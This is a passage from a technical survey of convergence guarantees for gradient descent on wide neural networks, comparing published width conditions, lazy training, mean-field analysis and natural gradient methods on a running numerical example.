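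Increasing the output scale a doesn't reduce the number of gradient descent steps, because the error shrinks at a rate proportional to a² in gradient flow but the largest safe step size falls like 1/a². A larger a does reduce how far the weights move. The bound on this distance, 2r0/σ0, falls like 1/a and is about 19 in the example with 320,000 neurons, where the starting weights have a norm of about 5,700. The difference between the trained network and its linear approximation on new inputs also shrinks like 1/a, which restricts what the network can learn.

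The theorem excludes the ReLU, but counting flips as in the previous section leads to the same conclusion. Each neuron moves a distance proportional to 1/a, while its initial distance |w_j·x_i| from each boundary does not depend on a. For large enough a, no neuron reaches a boundary, so no slope changes and the Jacobian stays constant throughout training. The paired ReLU network then needs only enough width to make σ0 positive.

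### Training only the output weights

The opposite choice is to freeze the hidden weights and train the output weights. Write the network as

f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x),

with trainable output weights v_j and no prefactor. The Jacobian is then the matrix Φ of the neurons' outputs, which never changes. So L = 0, and the condition 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² holds for any labels and any starting point as soon as Φ has rank n. By the earlier bound on Φ, a width of order n is enough for this, up to logarithms.

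Song and colleagues point out that an earlier result for deep networks achieved the ideal count of about n parameters, but that gradient descent changed only the last layer, so the problem was ordinary least squares.

### Training both layers

When both layers train, the Jacobian has two blocks. One is Φ, for the output weights. The other holds the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights, v_jφ'(w_j·x_i)x_i. Song and colleagues prove that about n^(3/2) weights are enough in this case if the activation is smooth. Their condition on the initial loss, without constants, is

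r0² ≤ σ0⁶/(L²‖J‖²),  or equivalently  L r0 ≤ σ0² × (σ0/‖J‖).

This condition is stricter than 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² by the factor σ0/‖J‖, up to constants. The factor arises because the proof bounds the path length by integrating the speed of the weights, instead of combining the error and the path length in one sum.

To arrive at n^(3/2), take random inputs of length 1 and standard Gaussian hidden weights, and start the output weights at a size of about 1/√(dm). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the four quantities are:

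- σ0 is at least √m, from the block Φ alone.
- ‖J‖ is √(mn). A neuron's average output is not zero for the activations they consider, so Φ contains a multiple of the all-ones matrix, whose norm is √(mn).
- L is ‖X‖, which is √(n/d).
- r0 is at most ‖X‖ as well, because they assume that the whole vector of n labels has length at most 1.

The condition becomes n/d ≤ m/√n, or

m ≥ n^(3/2)/d,

and multiplying by d gives n^(3/2) hidden weights.

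The lower bound on σ0 doesn't use the hidden block, so it is zero unless m ≥ n. Song and colleagues assume that n grows at least as fast as d², which makes their width n^(3/2)/d at least of order n, consistent with this limit. In the running example, however, d = 100 is larger than √n ≈ 32. The formula gives 316 neurons, but the proof needs at least 1,000. Those 1,000 neurons have 100,000 hidden weights, about three times n^(3/2) ≈ 32,000.

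The assumption on the labels also affects the count. If the vector of 1,000 labels has length 1, each label is typically about 0.03. For labels of order 1, as in the other sections, r0 is of order √n and the same calculation gives m ≥ n^(3/2)/√d, which is about 3,200 neurons in the running example. When d is of order √n, the number of weights is then n^(7/4) rather than n^(3/2).

### Do the output weights stay bounded?

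The estimate L ≈ ‖X‖ hides another assumption. The hidden block contains the output weights as factors, so the rate at which it changes depends on their size. The full bound is

L ≤ √2‖X‖(B + M‖v‖),

where B bounds the slope of the activation and ‖v‖ is the largest length the vector of output weights reaches. Song and colleagues assume that ‖v‖ stays below a constant multiple of B/M at every step of training. This is an assumption about where training goes, which a convergence proof would normally have to establish. They suggest enforcing it by projecting the output weights back after each step, but that is a different algorithm from plain gradient descent.

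They also show that, without the assumption, their path bound limits ‖v‖ to about ‖J‖r0/σ0², which is n/√(md). Substituting this into L raises the required number of weights to n^(5/3), or 100,000 in the running example, ignoring constants.

The assumption is unnecessary with the shorter path bound 2r0/σ0. Since r0 ≈ √n and σ0 ≈ √m, the total movement is at most of order √(n/m). This is at most a constant when m ≥ n, so the output weights cannot grow large.

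The same approach gives a better width condition, because the proof needs to follow only the block Φ. Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, which is at least ‖Φᵀr‖, and the error falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Let s be the length of the path. Then

d‖r‖/ds = −‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖ ≤ −σ_min(Φ).

If the activation's slope is at most 1, moving the hidden weights a distance s changes Φ by at most ‖X‖s. This is the same situation as in the convergence theorem, with ‖X‖ in place of L. The error therefore goes to zero if

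4‖X‖ r0 ≤ σ_min(Φ)²

at the start. The curvature of the activation and the size of the output weights do not appear, so the condition also covers the ReLU. Since σ_min(Φ)² is at least about mλ̃/2 for a wide enough network, where λ̃ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel for the output weights, the condition holds if m ≥ 8‖X‖r0/λ̃. For random data this is of order n/√d, which is less than n. A network wide enough for Φ to be well conditioned at the start is therefore also wide enough for training, apart from logarithms and constants.

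For the ReLU in the running example, with λ̃ ≈ 0.036 and very small starting output weights, 8‖X‖r0/λ̃ is about 29,000. The matrix Chernoff estimate for Φ at the start was 1.3 million, and this larger number determines the width. When only the hidden weights are trained, the corresponding number was 3 trillion.

The drawback is that the hidden weights contribute almost nothing to the kernel. At a width of 1.3 million, the eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ are at least about 23,000. The norm of the output weight vector stays below about 0.4, so the hidden weights' part of the kernel has no eigenvalue above 3. Gradient descent trains both layers, but the proof covers a network that is very close to linear regression on random features.

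How the two layers share the work depends on the parametrisation. If the network has the prefactor 1/√m and output weights that start at ±1, both blocks of the kernel are of order 1. Φ/√m then has a smallest singular value of about √λ̃ and changes at a rate of at most ‖X‖/√m. The condition becomes

m ≥ 64‖X‖² r0²/λ̃²,

which for random data is of order n²/d. This has the same form as the condition for hidden weights with a smooth activation, but it holds for the ReLU. In the running example it requires about 1.3 billion neurons. A theorem about "training both layers" can thus mean quite different things, depending on the starting sizes of the weights.

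### One wide layer in a deep network

Proofs for deep networks exploit the same block. The kernel K of a deep network is a sum over its layers, and dropping every term except the one for the output weights gives

λ_min(K) ≥ λ_min(FFᵀ),

where F is the matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs on the n training inputs. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, builds a proof for deep ReLU networks on this inequality. The proof tracks only F, so it never counts flips.

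The two-layer case, where F = Φ, shows how one step of gradient descent works. The change in the outputs splits into two parts:

f_{t+1} − f_t = Φ_t(v_{t+1} − v_t) + (Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t)v_{t+1}.

The first part, −ηΦ_tΦ_tᵀr_t, is the change that training the output weights alone would produce. It reduces the error at a rate of at least σ_min(Φ_t)². The second part comes from the movement of the hidden weights. One step moves them by at most η‖X‖‖v_t‖‖r_t‖, so this part has length at most about η‖X‖²‖v‖²‖r_t‖. If σ_min(Φ)² is several times ‖X‖²‖v‖², the error shrinks.

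To first order, the movement of the hidden weights also reduces the error, because their block of the kernel has no negative eigenvalues. Proving this would require the activation's slopes, which Nguyen avoids by treating the movement as if it could increase the error. The rest of the proof shows by induction that the weight matrices stay bounded, σ_min(F) stays above half its initial value α0, and the loss falls by at least the fraction ηα0²/8 at each step.

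The width that satisfies the conditions at the start depends on the initialisation:

| Network and start | Width of the last hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Any depth, output weights zero, hidden weights scaled up | n |
| Two layers, standard random start | n²/λ̃² |
| Any fixed depth, random start with smaller output weights | n³ max(m', d)³, up to logarithms |

Here m' is the width of the other hidden layers, and this width can be much smaller than n. Earlier proofs for deep ReLU networks required every hidden layer to have width of order n⁸.

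The linear width relies on the same device as the paired start. Zero output weights make the initial output zero, and multiplying the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive factor multiplies its output by that factor. Scaling up the hidden weights is therefore another way to choose a large output scale a. It requires no extra width, but practitioners do not use this initialisation.

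The quadratic result uses LeCun's initialisation, in which the variance of each weight is one over the number of inputs to its neuron. The square arises because the proof requires the output weights to move by at most 1. It bounds their speed by the norm of Φ times the error and sums this over all steps, which loses a factor of order ‖Φ‖/σ_min(Φ). For gradient flow, the one-sum argument above avoids this loss and gives a width of order n/λ̃, up to logarithms, from the same initialisation.

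The cubic width also includes a factor of max(m', d)³, which can make it much larger than n³. In the running example, the input dimension alone makes this factor a million, and the formula gives 10¹⁵ neurons before constants. If m' and d grow only like a very small power of n, the overall exponent of n is close to 3.

Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, instead make the first hidden layer the wide one, with at least n neurons. From the second hidden layer on, the widths never increase. Many practical networks have a similar shape, narrowing towards the output.

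The error signal must travel back from the output to the wide layer without vanishing. Each weight matrix maps the signal back to a layer at least as large, so it need not send any non-zero signal to zero. Its smallest singular value limits how much it can shrink the signal. Backpropagation also multiplies the signal by the activation's slope, so Nguyen and Mondelli assume that this slope is at least some γ > 0 and at most 1. This excludes the ReLU and softplus, but allows a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The guaranteed rate of convergence is then proportional to the product of the squared smallest singular values of the first layer's output matrix and of every weight matrix after the second.

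Here too, n neurons suffice with a suitable initialisation. The second weight matrix is zero or very small, which keeps the initial output small, and the later matrices are large. With LeCun's initialisation, a width of order n²/λ̃² suffices, times a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The paper also shows that λ̃ stays above a positive constant for well-behaved random inputs of equal length, provided that n is at most a fixed power of d and the activation is nonlinear with |φ(z)| ≤ |z|.

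None of these proofs can go below n neurons in the wide layer, which for a two-layer network means at least nd hidden weights.

### Natural gradient descent

Changing the training algorithm affects the number of steps more than the width. Gradient descent shrinks the error slowly along the eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues. Natural gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for the squared loss is JᵀJ up to a constant. With more weights than examples this matrix has no inverse. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, therefore use the generalised inverse, which gives the rule

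θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r_t.

For a linear model, the outputs then change by −ηJJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r_t = −ηr_t. Every component of the error is multiplied by 1 − η, so natural gradient descent with a step size of 1 removes the whole error in one step. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), gradient descent needed about 40 steps to reduce opposite errors a hundredfold.

For a network, Zhang and colleagues need two conditions. K must be invertible at the start, and J must stay within Cσ0/3 of its starting value at every point within distance 3r0/σ0, for some C < ½. With any step size up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², the squared error then shrinks by at least the factor 1 − η at every step. To see why, write the new error as

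r_{t+1} = (1 − η)r_t − η(J̄_t − J_t)J_tᵀ(J_tJ_tᵀ)⁻¹r_t,

where J̄_t is the average Jacobian along the step. Both J̄_t and J_t are within Cσ0/3 of the start, so they differ by at most 2Cσ0/3. The inverse contributes at most 1/(σ0(1 − C/3)). The last term is therefore smaller than 0.4η‖r_t‖, and the error shrinks by at least the fraction 0.6η.

The rate no longer depends on λ. For C = ¼, the largest allowed step size is 0.32, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 24 steps. The guarantee for gradient descent with softplus in the running example was about 510,000 steps.

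The width condition, on the other hand, stays essentially the same. If the Jacobian has Lipschitz constant L, the second condition holds when

L r0 ≤ Cσ0²/9,

which for C just below ½ is about σ0²/18, compared with σ0²/16 for gradient descent. With C = ¼, the constant 1/36 makes the required width five times as large as for gradient descent. For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues bound the flips much as Du and colleagues did and obtain a width of order n⁴/(λ⁴ε³), where ε is the allowed failure probability. As the width goes to infinity, C goes to zero, and natural gradient descent with a step size of 1 converges in a single step.

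Each step takes more computation because it requires solving a linear system with the n by n matrix K. This is easy for 1,000 examples, but for a million examples K has a trillion entries. K-FAC takes less computation because it replaces the Fisher matrix with a product of two smaller matrices, one built from the inputs and one from the slopes. Zhang and colleagues prove that it also reaches zero loss on wide two-layer ReLU networks. Its guaranteed rate depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is about 3.7 for the random inputs of the running example. In the width condition, the smallest eigenvalue of the slope matrix E[φ'(Xw)φ'(Xw)ᵀ] replaces λ. This eigenvalue is never larger than λ, so the proof for K-FAC generally requires a wider network than the proof for exact natural gradient descent.

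## Lazy training, and convergence when the weights move far

If 4Lr0 ≤ σ0², the weights stay within 2r0/σ0 of their random start and the Jacobian stays within σ0/2 of its starting value. This holds for any combination of width and output scale that satisfies the condition. For softplus in the running example, σ0 is about 0.12 and ‖J‖ is about 2.1, so the Jacobian changes by less than 3% in spectral norm.

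If the Jacobian did not change at all, the network would equal its linear approximation at the start,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0).

Training in which the network behaves almost like f_lin is called lazy. Gradient flow on f_lin is linear regression, so it ends at the exact solution nearest to θ_0, and its prediction for a new input x is

f(x; θ_0) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r_0,

where k(x) holds the inner products of ∇f(x; θ_0) with the gradients at the n training inputs. The random start fixes the functions that the model can combine, and the labels only determine their coefficients.

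### How close the network stays to its linear approximation

Convergence alone does not imply that the model and its linear approximation end up close. The condition allows the smallest singular value of the Jacobian to fall by half, and when it is smaller, the weights have to move further to remove the same error. For example, the one-weight model f(θ) = θ + θ²/2 with target −0.2 satisfies the condition, but training stops at θ = −0.2 for the linear approximation and at θ ≈ −0.225 for the model itself.

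The full theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds this gap. Let β be the largest singular value of J at the start. At every time, the weights of the two models differ by at most

180 L β² r0²/σ0⁵.

(A second bound, which does not vanish with L, is sometimes smaller.) On new inputs, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at most

(4L'/σ0² + 180 β'Lβ²/σ0⁵) r0²,

where β' and L' are the counterparts of β and L for new inputs, averaged over the data distribution.

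For random data with n ≥ d and a = 1, this bound is of order

n/√(md) + √(n⁵/(md⁴)).

The first term vanishes when m is well above n²/d, which is also the condition for convergence. The second vanishes only when m is well above n⁵/d⁴, which is larger by a factor of (n/d)³. In the running example, ignoring constants, convergence needs 10,000 neurons and closeness to the linear model needs 10 million. With the constants and the softplus estimates above, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 takes about 5 × 10²⁰ neurons, mostly because of the fifth power of σ0. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect the condition to be tight. For a network that starts with zero output, a larger output scale also brings it closer to the linear model.

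### The role of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Their criticism is that laziness comes from the scale of the model's output, which the usual normalisation sets implicitly, and has little to do with neural networks or with having many weights.

Their argument compares two effects of one small gradient step. With step size η, the loss ½‖r‖² falls by a fraction of about 2ηβ², if the gradient has length about βr0. The Jacobian changes by at most a fraction ηLr0. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the Jacobian changes, which happens when

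κ = L r0/β² is much less than 1.

This resembles the convergence condition, but with the largest singular value in place of the smallest. Multiplying the output by a divides κ by a if the initial error stays bounded. Any smooth model that starts with zero output and a nonzero Jacobian therefore becomes lazy when a is large enough.

Chizat and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't involve σ0. After the equivalent of k gradient steps of size 1/β², the outputs of the network and its linear approximation on the training inputs differ by at most k²κr0, if L and β hold throughout a large enough ball. A model can therefore be lazy even when it has too few weights to fit the labels. In that case, gradient flow at a large scale converges geometrically to a local minimum, and much better solutions may exist further away.

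For two-layer networks, the normalisation decides what happens as the width grows. If the prefactor is α(m) and a neuron's output averages to zero over its random weights, κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(mα(m)).

With α = 1/√m the bound tends to zero as m grows, so wide networks are lazy, but with α = 1/m it stays of order 1.

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training helps on new data. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons generated the labels, and "student" networks with 50 neurons trained both layers on 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions. The students' weights were paired so that their initial output was zero. As the standard deviation of the initial weights grew, the test loss rose and then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Stopping training at the best moment did not remove the effect. In a two-dimensional version with 15 inputs, training loss fell almost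 to zero with both small and large initial weights, but the neurons turned towards the teacher's directions only when the weights were small. In another experiment, widening a student increased its test error with prefactor 1/√m, while the error stayed close to zero with prefactor 1/m.

They then trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To make the networks lazy, they subtracted each network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by 10⁷.

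| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did worse than linear methods with hand-designed or random features, which reach 82% to 84%.

The lazy networks did not fit even the training images, so the gap to standard training is partly a failure of optimisation, not just of generalisation. They had enough weights to fit the images, but Chizat and colleagues found that the linearised models were badly conditioned, so gradient descent made hardly any progress along some directions. Another group had reached 77.4% with a linearised network whose architecture avoids this problem. Bad conditioning is also a problem for the convergence theory, because its guaranteed rate depends on σ0 and the guarantee is weak when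 σ0 is tiny.

The convergence theorem is only about training error. A network can reach zero training error in many ways that differ on new inputs, and Bartlett and colleagues likewise note that convergence to a global minimum does not settle how well a network generalises. But theorists also wanted to know why networks in practice reach zero training error, and the theorem does not explain that either if the weights of those networks move far. Chizat and colleagues do not deny that very wide networks are lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

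### Test error in the lazy regime

Because a lazy network is a linear model, its test error can be analysed precisely. Montanari and Zhong did this in the same setting as their limit for the smallest eigenvalue of K, with n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). They showed that the linearised network has nearly the same test error as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) on polynomials of degree at most ℓ.

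The expansion of the expected kernel in powers of XXᵀ explains the equivalence. On the training inputs, the powers above the ℓ-th together act like v times the identity matrix, where v is the limiting smallest eigenvalue. For a new input x, the same powers of x·x_i are almost zero. The prediction is therefore that of kernel ridge regression with penalty v, using only the low powers in the kernel. The network fits the training labels exactly, but the part of the fit that comes from the high powers barely affects its predictions at other inputs.

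For the ReLU in the running example, ℓ is 1. The low-degree part of the kernel is ¼XXᵀ and v is ¼, so the prediction is approximately

x·Xᵀ(XXᵀ + I)⁻¹y,

which is linear regression with penalty 1. It recovers a linear relationship between inputs and labels, shrunk by 5% to 18% depending on the direction, but learns almost nothing about quadratic terms. If the labels come from a single ReLU neuron, 27% of their variance lies in terms of degree two and higher. This probably explains much of the plateau in the teacher-student experiment, which also had 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions. To learn a general polynomial of degree k, a lazy network needs on the order of d^k samples.

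For classification, the results assume instead that the linearised features separate the classes. Suppose that there is a direction u of length 1 in weight space with y_i ∇f(x_i; θ_0)·u ≥ γ for labels y_i = ±1. The number γ is the margin. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, show that a ReLU network of depth D trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss then has an expected loss on new inputs of order

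D⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. The required width is of order D¹⁶/γ⁸ and depends on n only through logarithms. Earlier bounds for deep ReLU networks fell only like 1/√n, and those for deep smooth networks grew exponentially with depth. The weights stay near the start throughout, so this is still a result about lazy networks.

The bound is only useful if γ is large. For any labels y, the vector JᵀK⁻¹y produces the output y_i at the i-th training input and has length at most √n/σ0, so the margin is at least σ0/√n. If the margin is no larger than that, nγ² is only σ0² and the bound exceeds 1. A positive σ0 ensures that the network can fit any labels, but low test error also requires labels that suit the initial features.

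### Output scales of order 1/√m

The normalisation 1/m corresponds to a = a0/√m in the notation used here, with a0 fixed. Then σ0² = a0²λ/m and L is at most a0M‖X‖/m. Both fall like 1/m while r0 stays of order √n, so the width cancels from the condition 4Lr0 ≤ σ0². For random data, the condition of Bartlett and colleagues becomes a0 ≥ Cn/√d. If we ignore constants, this requires a0 ≥ 100 in the running example, so no width satisfies the condition when a0 = 1.

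The failure reflects a real change in training. By the earlier lower bound on the distance to any solution, the weights must move at least

r0/(aB‖X‖) = √m r0/(a0B‖X‖).

For softplus, labels ±1 and a0 = 1 in the running example, this minimum distance is about 7.6√m. The starting weights have length 10√m, so they must move by at least about 76% of their initial length, for any number of neurons. At a = 1 the minimum distance is about 7.6, which is only 0.76/√m of the initial length.

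This calculation assumes that training removes the whole error. Without that assumption, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the relative movement is at least of order √(d/n), so it doesn't vanish as the width grows. They leave its exact size open.

### Neurons as an evolving distribution

When the weights move this far, the tangent kernel changes during training and its initial value no longer describes the whole path. The usual alternative is mean-field theory, which describes the network by the distribution of its neurons. With prefactor a0/m, the output is a0 times the average of vφ(w·x) over all neurons, where v is a neuron's output weight. Define

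ψ(w) = Σ_i r_i φ(w·x_i).

In suitable units of time, which run m times faster than ordinary gradient flow, a neuron follows

dv/dt = −a0ψ(w),  dw/dt = −a0v∇ψ(w).

If the output weights are fixed, as in most of the earlier proofs, only the second equation applies. Neurons affect each other only through the errors r_i, so neurons that start with equal weights keep equal weights. As m → ∞, the distribution of neurons converges over any fixed period to the solution of a partial differential equation. Bartlett and colleagues state a theorem of this kind that requires an activation with a bounded and Lipschitz slope and bounded initial output weights.

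The output is linear in the distribution, so the loss is a convex function of it. Gradient flow can still get stuck, because it can only move existing neurons. A distribution minimises the loss if and only if ψ(w) = 0 for every w, but training stops whenever ψ and v∇ψ vanish at the weights of the existing neurons. Suppose that all softplus neurons start at w = 0, their output weights sum to zero, and the labels satisfy Σ_i y_i = 0 and Σ_i y_i x_i = 0. Then no neuron ever moves, although neurons with other weights could reduce the loss.

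A well-spread distribution of neurons avoids this problem. If the activation is analytic, such as softplus, and the neurons' weight vectors fill even a small ball when training stops, then ψ vanishes on that ball and therefore everywhere. Convergence proofs have to show that the distribution can't collapse onto a few isolated points during training.

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend a 2018 theorem by Chizat and Bach to more activations. They prove that if the distribution of neurons converges in the Wasserstein-2 distance, its limit is a global minimiser of the loss. This distance measures how far one must move the neurons to turn one distribution into another. The theorem assumes that both layers train, the loss is convex, each neuron's output has a bounded and Lipschitz derivative with respect to its hidden weights,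 and the initial distribution has neurons near every possible weight, as a Gaussian does.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the distribution of neurons converges to a limit that is not a minimiser. Then ψ is nonzero somewhere, say negative. If a neuron there has a positive output weight v, that weight grows, since v² grows at the rate −2a0vψ(w). An escape region is a set of weights in which this growth never stops as long as the distribution stays near the supposed limit. The initial distribution puts some neurons in the region, so the average of v² over all neurons grows without bound, which contradicts convergence.

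Most of the effort goes into finding such regions. Petit and colleagues construct them for bounded activations such as tanh, and for activations that become linear for large inputs, such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Each construction needs further assumptions. The one for activations like GELU may require continuously distributed inputs, so it does not directly cover a finite training set. Another allows finite data but assumes that ψ² has a non-degenerate local maximum.

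The theorem assumes that the distribution converges and does not prove it. Under that assumption, the training loss of a sufficiently wide finite network eventually comes within any chosen ε of the minimum, but the theorem does not give the width or time required. Petit and colleagues mention one stronger result at this scaling. Chen and co-authors prove geometric convergence for fixed output weights when the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d.

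### Stationary points for general architectures

Another way to leave the lazy regime is to prove a weaker result for a broader class of networks. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime*, covers deep networks with residual connections, including transformers. The activations must be analytic, which excludes the ReLU, and the training inputs must come from a distribution with a density. One block must have more neurons than the training set has output values (n, if each input has a single output).

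For almost every starting point, gradient descent then reaches a region where the gradient of the loss has length at most ε. The step size must be below a limit that depends on the loss near the start, and it must avoid finitely many exceptional values. The theorem also allows an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks before training. Another condition relates the direction of the gradient to the direction toward some stationary point. This condition always holds with some constant, but a bad constant makes the permitted steps very small.

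Wang shows that the tangent kernel K has a positive smallest eigenvalue at every step. The determinant of K is an analytic function of the weights that is not identically zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero, which the iterates avoid for almost every starting point. The loss therefore falls at every step until the gradient is small. But the eigenvalue can tend to zero along the path, and then the loss may stall above zero, because a small gradient implies a small error only if the smallest singular value of the Jacobian is bounded below. Wang's argument lacks this bound, which the lazy argument provides.

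Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimiser. This does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a global minimiser, because the iterates can approach a stationary point in that set without entering the set.

### Using noise to control the kernel

Tsipory and colleagues keep a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K but replace the argument that the weights stay close to their initial values. They use gradient flow with noise and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. This flow's equilibrium density is proportional to e^(−βℓ) times the density of the Gaussian initial weights, where ℓ is half the mean squared error and β is now the inverse temperature, so a larger β means less noise.

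The distribution of the weights never moves further from equilibrium, by a version of the second law of thermodynamics. The equilibrium is close to the starting distribution when β is not too large, so events that are rare at the start remain rare at all times. The smallest eigenvalue is too small at the start with probability roughly e^(−cm/n), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the data. The bound on this probability weakens to about e^(−cm/(βn)) during training, so the width has to exceed βn.

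Less noise therefore requires a wider network. More noise leaves a larger final loss, of order n/β for two-layer networks with unscaled outputs and n²/β for deep ones. To bring the loss below a fixed target, β must be of order n or n², respectively, and the width of order n² or n³, up to logarithms. The theorem requires smooth activations, with a bounded activation in the last hidden layer, and inputs distinct enough to give a positive smallest eigenvalue at infinite width.

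Two-layer networks trained with noise can reach zero loss if the noise is later turned off and training continues with ordinary gradient flow. When d grows more slowly than √n, a width of order n², up to logarithms, is enough for this to succeed with probability tending to one. The proof treats the gradient-flow phase as lazy training from a new starting point, using the convergence argument of Song and colleagues to show that the weights stay close to where the noise left them.

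In an experiment with a two-layer network, the direction of the Jacobian changed substantially under noise, and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from the neurons' outputs stayed positive. This is evidence that the noisy network was not lazy, but it doesn't show that the network learned useful features, because noise and weight decay alone would gradually replace the starting weights with fresh Gaussian ones. That would change the Jacobian completely even if the labels had no effect. Tsipory and colleagues were unable to extend their proof to the mean-field scaling.

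## Comparing the published width conditions with each other and with experiments

For 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, published theorems require widths ranging from 10 to 10¹⁸ neurons, ignoring constants. The table below puts the main conditions in one normalisation, with random inputs of length 1, so ‖X‖² is of order n/d. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and the last column also sets λ, λ̃ and the allowed failure probability ε to 1.

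| Result | Activation | Trained weights | Width m | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting weights (necessary) | any | hidden | n/d | 10 |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021, paired neurons and a large output scale | smooth | hidden | n/d, λ in the constant | 10 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | smooth | hidden | n²/(dλ²) | 10⁴ |
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | hidden | n⁶/(λ⁴ε³) | 10¹⁸ |
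| Song and Yang, 2019, any data | ReLU | hidden | n⁴/λ⁴ | 10¹² |
| Song and Yang, 2019, random data | ReLU | hidden | n⁴/(d²λ⁴) | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | ReLU | hidden | n⁴/(d³λ⁴) | 10⁶ |
| Razborov, 2022 | ReLU | hidden, or both | the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴, λ in the constant | 10⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | smooth or ReLU | output | n/λ̃ | 1,000 |
| Nguyen, 2021 | ReLU | both | n²/λ̃² | 10⁶ |
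| Song and colleagues, 2021 | smooth | both | n^(3/2)/d, but at least n | 1,000 |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022 | ReLU | both | n^1.25 | 5,600 |

The last column is useful only for comparing exponents. When constants and realistic values of λ were included, the hidden-weight proofs at a = 1 needed at least 28 million neurons for softplus and trillions for the ReLU.

For ReLU networks with trained hidden weights, the required width fell from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴ in four years. The last factor of 100 comes from Razborov's *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, which refines the flip count of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. Their count allows the whole movement of the weights, a distance of order √n, to push neurons across the boundary of every input. But the weights cannot move that far along all inputs at once. The squared changes of w_j·x_i, summed over all neurons and inputs, are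 at most n‖X‖², or n²/d, so the average per input is at most n/d instead of n. Repeating the count with this average lowers the required width from n⁴/d³ to n⁴/d⁴. The additional requirement m ≥ n rules out flips concentrating on a few inputs.

Razborov's theorem allows a narrower network than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's, but it requires much smaller steps. In the common normalisation, its step size is at most of order d/(nm), compared with d/n for theirs. With m = 10⁴ neurons, its upper bound on the number of steps is therefore about 10,000 times larger.

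### How a width condition can mislead

Some conditions are stated in neurons and others in weights. Song and colleagues mix the two in the scaling column of their comparison table. The n⁶ of Du and colleagues and the n² of Song and Yang are widths, while the n² of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi and Song and colleagues' own n^(3/2) are numbers of weights. The table also lists the n² of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi under the ReLU, but that condition is for smooth activations. Their condition for the ReLU is n⁴/d² weights.

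The eigenvalue λ complicates the comparison more than the units do. Karhadkar and colleagues point out that many papers assume or prove that λ is positive without giving a quantitative lower bound. The ReLU condition of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi is n⁴ at worst with λ held constant, but n¹²/δ⁴ at worst with their own bound on λ for δ-separated inputs. Setting λ to 1 also favours some rows over others. In the running example λ is about 0.14 for the ReLU and 0.014 for softplus, so comparing 10⁶ with 10⁴ leaves out a tenfold difference in λ.

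Song and colleagues also scale the labels differently from Du and colleagues. They assume that the norm of the whole label vector is of order 1, whereas Du and colleagues assume that each label is of order 1. Under the latter assumption, Song and colleagues' 1,000 neurons become about 3,200.

Freezing a layer can make a width condition look better or worse than it is. In the table, training the output weights alone takes 1,000 neurons, and training the hidden weights of a smooth network takes 10,000. But the first problem is linear regression with 1,000 trainable weights, while the second is non-convex and has a million. Du and colleagues add that the two kinds of training produce different prediction functions, even when both reach zero training loss.

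An assumption about all of training can look like a condition on the starting point. For example, Song and colleagues list their bound on the output weights in the same line as the normalisation of the inputs. A reader can spot such an assumption by its index, which covers all steps k ≥ 0 and not only step 0.

The failure probability in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's corollary for softplus includes the terms 2/n, e^(−d/4) and (2n + 1)e^(−γd), where γ is an unspecified constant, and none of these shrinks as the network gets wider. In the running example the last term is below 1 only if γ exceeds 0.076, and for a smaller γ the corollary guarantees nothing. Part of this is unavoidable, because the inputs are random too and widening the network cannot fix an unlucky data set. Du and colleagues let the reader choose the failure probability ε, but a smaller ε requires a wider network. Setting ε to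 1% multiplies 10¹⁸ by a million.

Theorems about gradient flow do not automatically cover gradient descent. Du and colleagues prove that a width of order n⁶ log(m/ε)/(λ⁴ε³) is enough when both layers train, but only for gradient flow. Their theorem for gradient descent covers training only the hidden weights. The result from Bartlett and colleagues in the table is also for gradient flow.

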